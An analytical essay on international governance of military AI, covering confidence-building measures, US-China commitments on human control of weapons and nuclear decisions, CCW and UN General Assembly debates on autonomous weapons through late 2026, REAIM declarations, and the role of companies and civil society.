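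In 2023 Sarah Shoker and colleagues published *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The paper focuses on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and covers six groups of measures: crisis hotlines; sharing information about incidents; documents that describe a model's abilities and limits; ways to mark AI-generated content; joint exercises and attempts to make models fail; and sharing data sets and evaluations.

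Companies could carry out several of these measures themselves, a possibility Kozyulin's proposals do not account for. But while a company might publish the limits of a commercial chatbot to reassure customers, an army that did the same for its targeting software would mainly help its enemies. Miotto considers such disclosures unlikely between hostile states.

Miotto's own plan is closest to Kozyulin's. He doubts that states will amend the Vienna Document soon, so he wants them to borrow from it voluntarily, inside and outside Europe. They would exchange information on AI budgets, doctrines and weapons, demonstrate new systems, and keep a shared record of accidents. He leaves out observing exercises because he considers it too intrusive. OSCE states set a precedent in cybersecurity by adopting 16 voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016. Two OSCE bodies also discussed between 2019 and 2021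 whether to update existing arms-control agreements for military AI. Talks have since continued in other formats, which include the OSCE's Asian partner countries.

He also proposes contact points for emergencies. If faulty navigation sends a drone into a rival's airspace, its owner could quickly explain that the flight was an accident. But a state that had sent the drone on purpose would give the same explanation. Miotto's shared record of accidents might help, since a government that has reported earlier failures of the same model will be easier to believe.

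### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement resembles the nuclear launch measure in the table, but only two nuclear powers took part and they set up no means of verification. It also leaves each country free to use AI in early warning or in the advice its leader receives before deciding.

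Horowitz and Scharre argued that cheating on such a promise would do little harm, since most states would promise only what they already did. By the same reasoning, the promise changes little at first, but it could matter later if one of the two governments came under pressure to automate.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments took a more practical step, announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident, so the channel might deal with a stray military drone, a cyberattack by a civilian model, or both.

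China's Foreign Ministry said China and the US would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In an accident involving an autonomous weapon, those military communications may matter more than the AI safety channel.

The record of the November 2026 talks in Shenzhen is less solid. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result in a television interview the day after the leaders met. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is broader than the second. An air-defence system that shoots down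 one drone by itself would break the first, but probably not the second.

Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase could also apply to civilian AI. Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Until the two governments publish a text, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the firmer commitment, though it covers far less.

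### What would show that such measures work

The history that Horowitz and Scharre review is mixed, and it is hard to prove that a telephone call prevented a war. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border and still fought there in 2020. But the two sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and this probably reduced deaths. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

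An agreement may have reduced incidents even if some still occur. To measure its effect, researchers could compare the number of dangerous encounters per patrol before and after the agreement, both in the waters it covers and in similar waters where no agreement applies. Navies could begin recording close encounters with unmanned vehicles now, while there are still few rules, to provide a baseline for later comparison.

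The best evidence about the US-China channel would come from a real accident. The channel would have worked if one government called within hours and the other cancelled an alert or held back a response because of what it heard. It would also be a good sign if a government reported a failure that its rival had not noticed, because a government risks more by admitting a failure than by announcing a successful exercise. An unanswered call during a crisis would be strong evidence against the channel, even if every earlier scheduled meeting had gone well.

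## Is existing law enough, and should the UN make new rules?

Confidence-building measures do not remove any weapons, and some of the workshop's participants doubted that current international law could cover every aspect of military AI. This raises the question of whether states also need new rules. Governments were already debating that question for autonomous weapons before the workshop, and they have since begun debating it for the rest of military AI.

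### Three answers, and who gives them

Some governments think existing law is enough. They argue that if nobody can use a particular autonomous weapon in line with international humanitarian law, its use is already illegal, and that experts should focus on how existing rules apply. In 2018 Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed treaty negotiations. Russia and the United States still lead the opposition. South Korea and Australia have since sponsored UN resolutions on military AI, but only to continue discussions among states.

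A political declaration would commit governments publicly but not legally. It is quicker to write than a treaty and does not need parliamentary approval. France and Germany proposed one for autonomous weapons in 2017, and Switzerland favoured the idea in 2019. All three may have changed their positions since. In September 2025 they were among 42 parties to the CCW that said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, in a joint statement that Brazil delivered. But Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin point out in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) that the statement does not specify whether the instrument should be legally binding, so a government that still preferred a declaration could have signed it.

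Other governments want a treaty. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating one. Austria and Brazil tried again before the CCW's conference of November 2026, joined by Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. By then, nearly 100 countries supported binding negotiations, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The most widely supported design is a two-tier treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with humanitarian law and set limits and requirements for all others.

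China's position is hard to classify. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that met several conditions. One was that nobody could switch the weapon off once it was running, and few armies would want a weapon like that.

### What existing law requires of a human

Both camps agree that existing law applies. The first of the 11 guiding principles that CCW members adopted in 2019 says so. The second says that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Other principles call for weapons reviews and safeguards against hacking and theft. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* adds that human rights law also applies.

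The principles do not settle how much a human must do. Since 2024 the CCW's expert group has worked on a draft called the "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, updates after each round. Most states accept the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" but disagree about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argue that humanitarian law already implicitly requires such control. The United States says that control and judgement are useful guidance on how to obey the law but are not legal requirements. India and Israel have asked whether the phrase would apply at every stage, from design to use.

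Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search a large area for six hours and attack any enemy radar it finds, and nobody can follow or recall it. Under Austria's reading of existing law, the commander may have broken the law by giving up control, even if the drone hits only radars, while under the American reading the lack of control is not in itself a violation. A government that says existing law is enough therefore has to say which reading it means. This disagreement is the best argument for a new text, though not necessarily a treaty. An agreed interpretation of humanitarian law could also settle the question if the major military powers accepted it.

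The experts also spent much of 2025 discussing what counts as an autonomous weapon. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to delete it, because a weapon designed to destroy equipment might not be covered by rules on lethal weapons but could still injure people. The ICRC suggested clarifying that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. This proposal won wide support, at first even from Israel and the United States.

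States also disagreed on a second point, whether the definition should require a weapon to "identify" its targets as well as select and attack them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted this requirement, warning that a looser definition could cover ordinary guided missiles. Most others, including Britain and Switzerland, thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see vested interests behind both arguments, since the wording affects which weapons a future instrument would not cover.

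On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The November conference still had to decide what to do with the text.

### The votes in New York

No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding. Austria has sponsored one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee approved the 2024 resolution by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In the full Assembly, 166 states voted for it, according to United Nations records. The Assembly voted on three resolutions about military uses of AI on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More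 Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | CCW members should finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations |
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Humans should keep control of nuclear command systems |

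Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed all three. China, Poland and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons, although Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the broader resolution on military AI. A state that does not want negotiations on a weapon can easily support three days of talks about AI.

France, Britain and the United States were among the states that voted against the nuclear resolution. The US vote came a year after Biden's agreement with Xi in Lima. The resolution goes further than that agreement because it covers the whole system of nuclear command and communications.

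The American votes had changed since 2024, when the United States supported the resolutions on both autonomous weapons and military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation told the First Committee the military AI text could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution only arranged a meeting and a summary of it, so the objection was to what such meetings might lead to. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli shift on autonomous weapons partly to the change of government in Washington and to rising international tensions.

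In the First Committee's October 2026 vote, 163 states supported the autonomous weapons resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has stayed almost level for three years. The size of the majority was never the obstacle, and more such votes are unlikely to change the positions of the few states that matter most.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

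The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. The expert group's three-year mandate was running out, and Guterres had set a year-end deadline for starting treaty negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gave his personal account of the week in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). He says that the quarrel was over the European Union's right to speak and that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates met informally all week, so they could not review the convention, as they had come to do.

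After a night of bargaining, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf says that the text does not use the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". The text leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the last one. From 2024 to 2026, the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". They must now try to write the instrument itself. But they still need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 just as easily as in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might be viewed less favourably. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it put off the problem for two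 more years.

Activists blamed Russia and the United States, but mainly Russia, for the weak wording. They say both countries want more freedom to develop these weapons. That motive is compatible with treaty opponents' official argument that existing law is sufficient. A government that plans to use autonomous weapons and believes it can do so lawfully has little to gain from a treaty, especially if it doubts that anyone could verify a rival's software.

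Treaty supporters could take the matter from the CCW to the General Assembly, or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if the Geneva talks stay blocked. Most states still preferred the CCW in 2025, because a treaty that the main developers of autonomous weapons had not joined would leave them free to continue.

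The mine ban is a precedent, but it is also a warning that states may leave a treaty when they feel threatened, which is when its limits would matter. When the General Assembly voted on the ban in December 2025, several countries reportedly intended to withdraw from it. The treaty would no longer bind them once they left.

### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

In 2019 the participants thought discussion of this wider field was underdeveloped. The UN first took it up as a separate subject in December 2024, when the General Assembly passed a resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea asking the Secretary-General to collect views on it.

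Guterres published the resulting report in June 2025. Thirty-one member states sent submissions for it, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, so the participants' complaint still applied six years later.

Like Sisson's earlier summary, the report lists risks such as loss of human control and unintended escalation. Many contributors thought the danger was greatest where AI supports decisions to use force. States named 11 priorities for further talks, including shared definitions, transparency and confidence-building, and AI that directly supports combat. Guterres recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" for the whole subject. He also urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans will make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

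The informal exchanges that followed, from 15 to 17 June 2026, covered systems that the talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out, among them the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier in the year. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to sharing information. Klare reports that Russia adamantly opposed any binding measure and that the United States did not attend. Participants agreed on little beyond continuing to talk. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare follow-up steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

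The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could become a permanent forum that brings scattered initiatives together, but that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

A treaty on military AI as a whole would be premature. States have not agreed what it should cover, and a rule suited to a targeting program would make little sense for one that schedules engine repairs. A narrower duty seems more realistic, such as testing any system that recommends targets and recording who approved each strike.

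### Political commitments outside the UN

Governments have tried to move faster through two initiatives. The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in the Netherlands in 2023, with later ones in South Korea and Spain. In November 2023 the United States issued the final version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise, among other things, to train their personnel in the limits of AI, test systems rigorously and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

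These promises are sensible and states can start keeping them immediately, but nobody checks whether they do, and support is uneven. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña in 2026, only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Some contributors to Guterres's report feared that initiatives outside the UN would fragment the work and undermine more inclusive talks.

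The main weakness of relying on political commitments is that a new government can change course, as happened in the United States. The administration that led the 2023 declaration voted for the UN's military AI resolution in 2024, but its successor voted against the next one. Countries can also leave treaties, but they usually have to give formal notice and explain their decision publicly.

### Did companies and civil society gain a role?

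The General Assembly opened the June 2026 exchanges to the "full participation" of academia and civil society, including "the scientific and technical community and industry", according to the invitation UNODA (2026) sent to governments. Privacy International, an advocacy group, took recommendations to the meeting, which it sets out in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026). Of the 49 submissions to Guterres's report, 18 came from outside governments, including from industry and civil society.

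This kind of access is close to the workshop's multistakeholder format, but it carries no vote, and the exchanges had no power to make decisions. When the CCW met in November to decide on a mandate, one state objected to the European Union's right to speak as an observer, and the conference could not formally start. Companies and campaigners therefore have little assurance of being heard there.

Companies have also not clearly gained the place on weapons-review committees that the workshop's participants wanted. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), a paper published by the UN disarmament office, suggests that states could use their contracts to make companies carry out legal reviews of their own products, in addition to the state's review. This would reach further than the workshop's proposal, because a contract can also cover software that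 is not a weapon. But a company would be judging a product it hopes to sell, which makes the conflict of interest worse unless the state checks the result.

Companies have more influence as suppliers. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. For a time, Anthropic's terms of use restricted autonomous weapons more strictly than anything the CCW had produced. But such terms cover only one company's products, and an army can look for another supplier.

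### Did the collection influence any of this?

There is little sign that the collection influenced later UN work. The paper by Unal and Richard is the most likely to have drawn on it, because UNODA published that paper and had also convened the 2019 workshop. The paper repeats several of the workshop participants' ideas, including good practice in design, confidence-building measures and a larger role for industry. But neither its executive summary nor its introduction mentions the collection. According to the introduction, the paper came out of a conference that UNODA and South Korea held in Geneva in December 2023, with about 150 participants, and a separate review of the literature.

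The timing does not support the case for the collection's influence either, and the steps that led to the UN discussions can be explained without it. Bruun and colleagues say policymakers began paying more attention to military AI in 2023, three years after the collection appeared and the year of the first REAIM summit. The Netherlands and South Korea started those summits and then sponsored the UN resolutions. The 2024 resolution led to Guterres's report, which provided the agenda for the 2026 exchanges.

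The 2023 American declaration resembles the workshop's list even more closely, since both include training, testing and legal reviews. But any group of specialists asked how to make military AI safer would probably name those three, and Guterres's 2018 agenda had already called for more openness about weapons reviews. To show influence, a historian would need a citation in a government's working paper, or an official who recalled using the collection to draft one. People who attended the workshop may have raised its ideas in later talks, but this is hard to trace because Sisson's summary does not name them.
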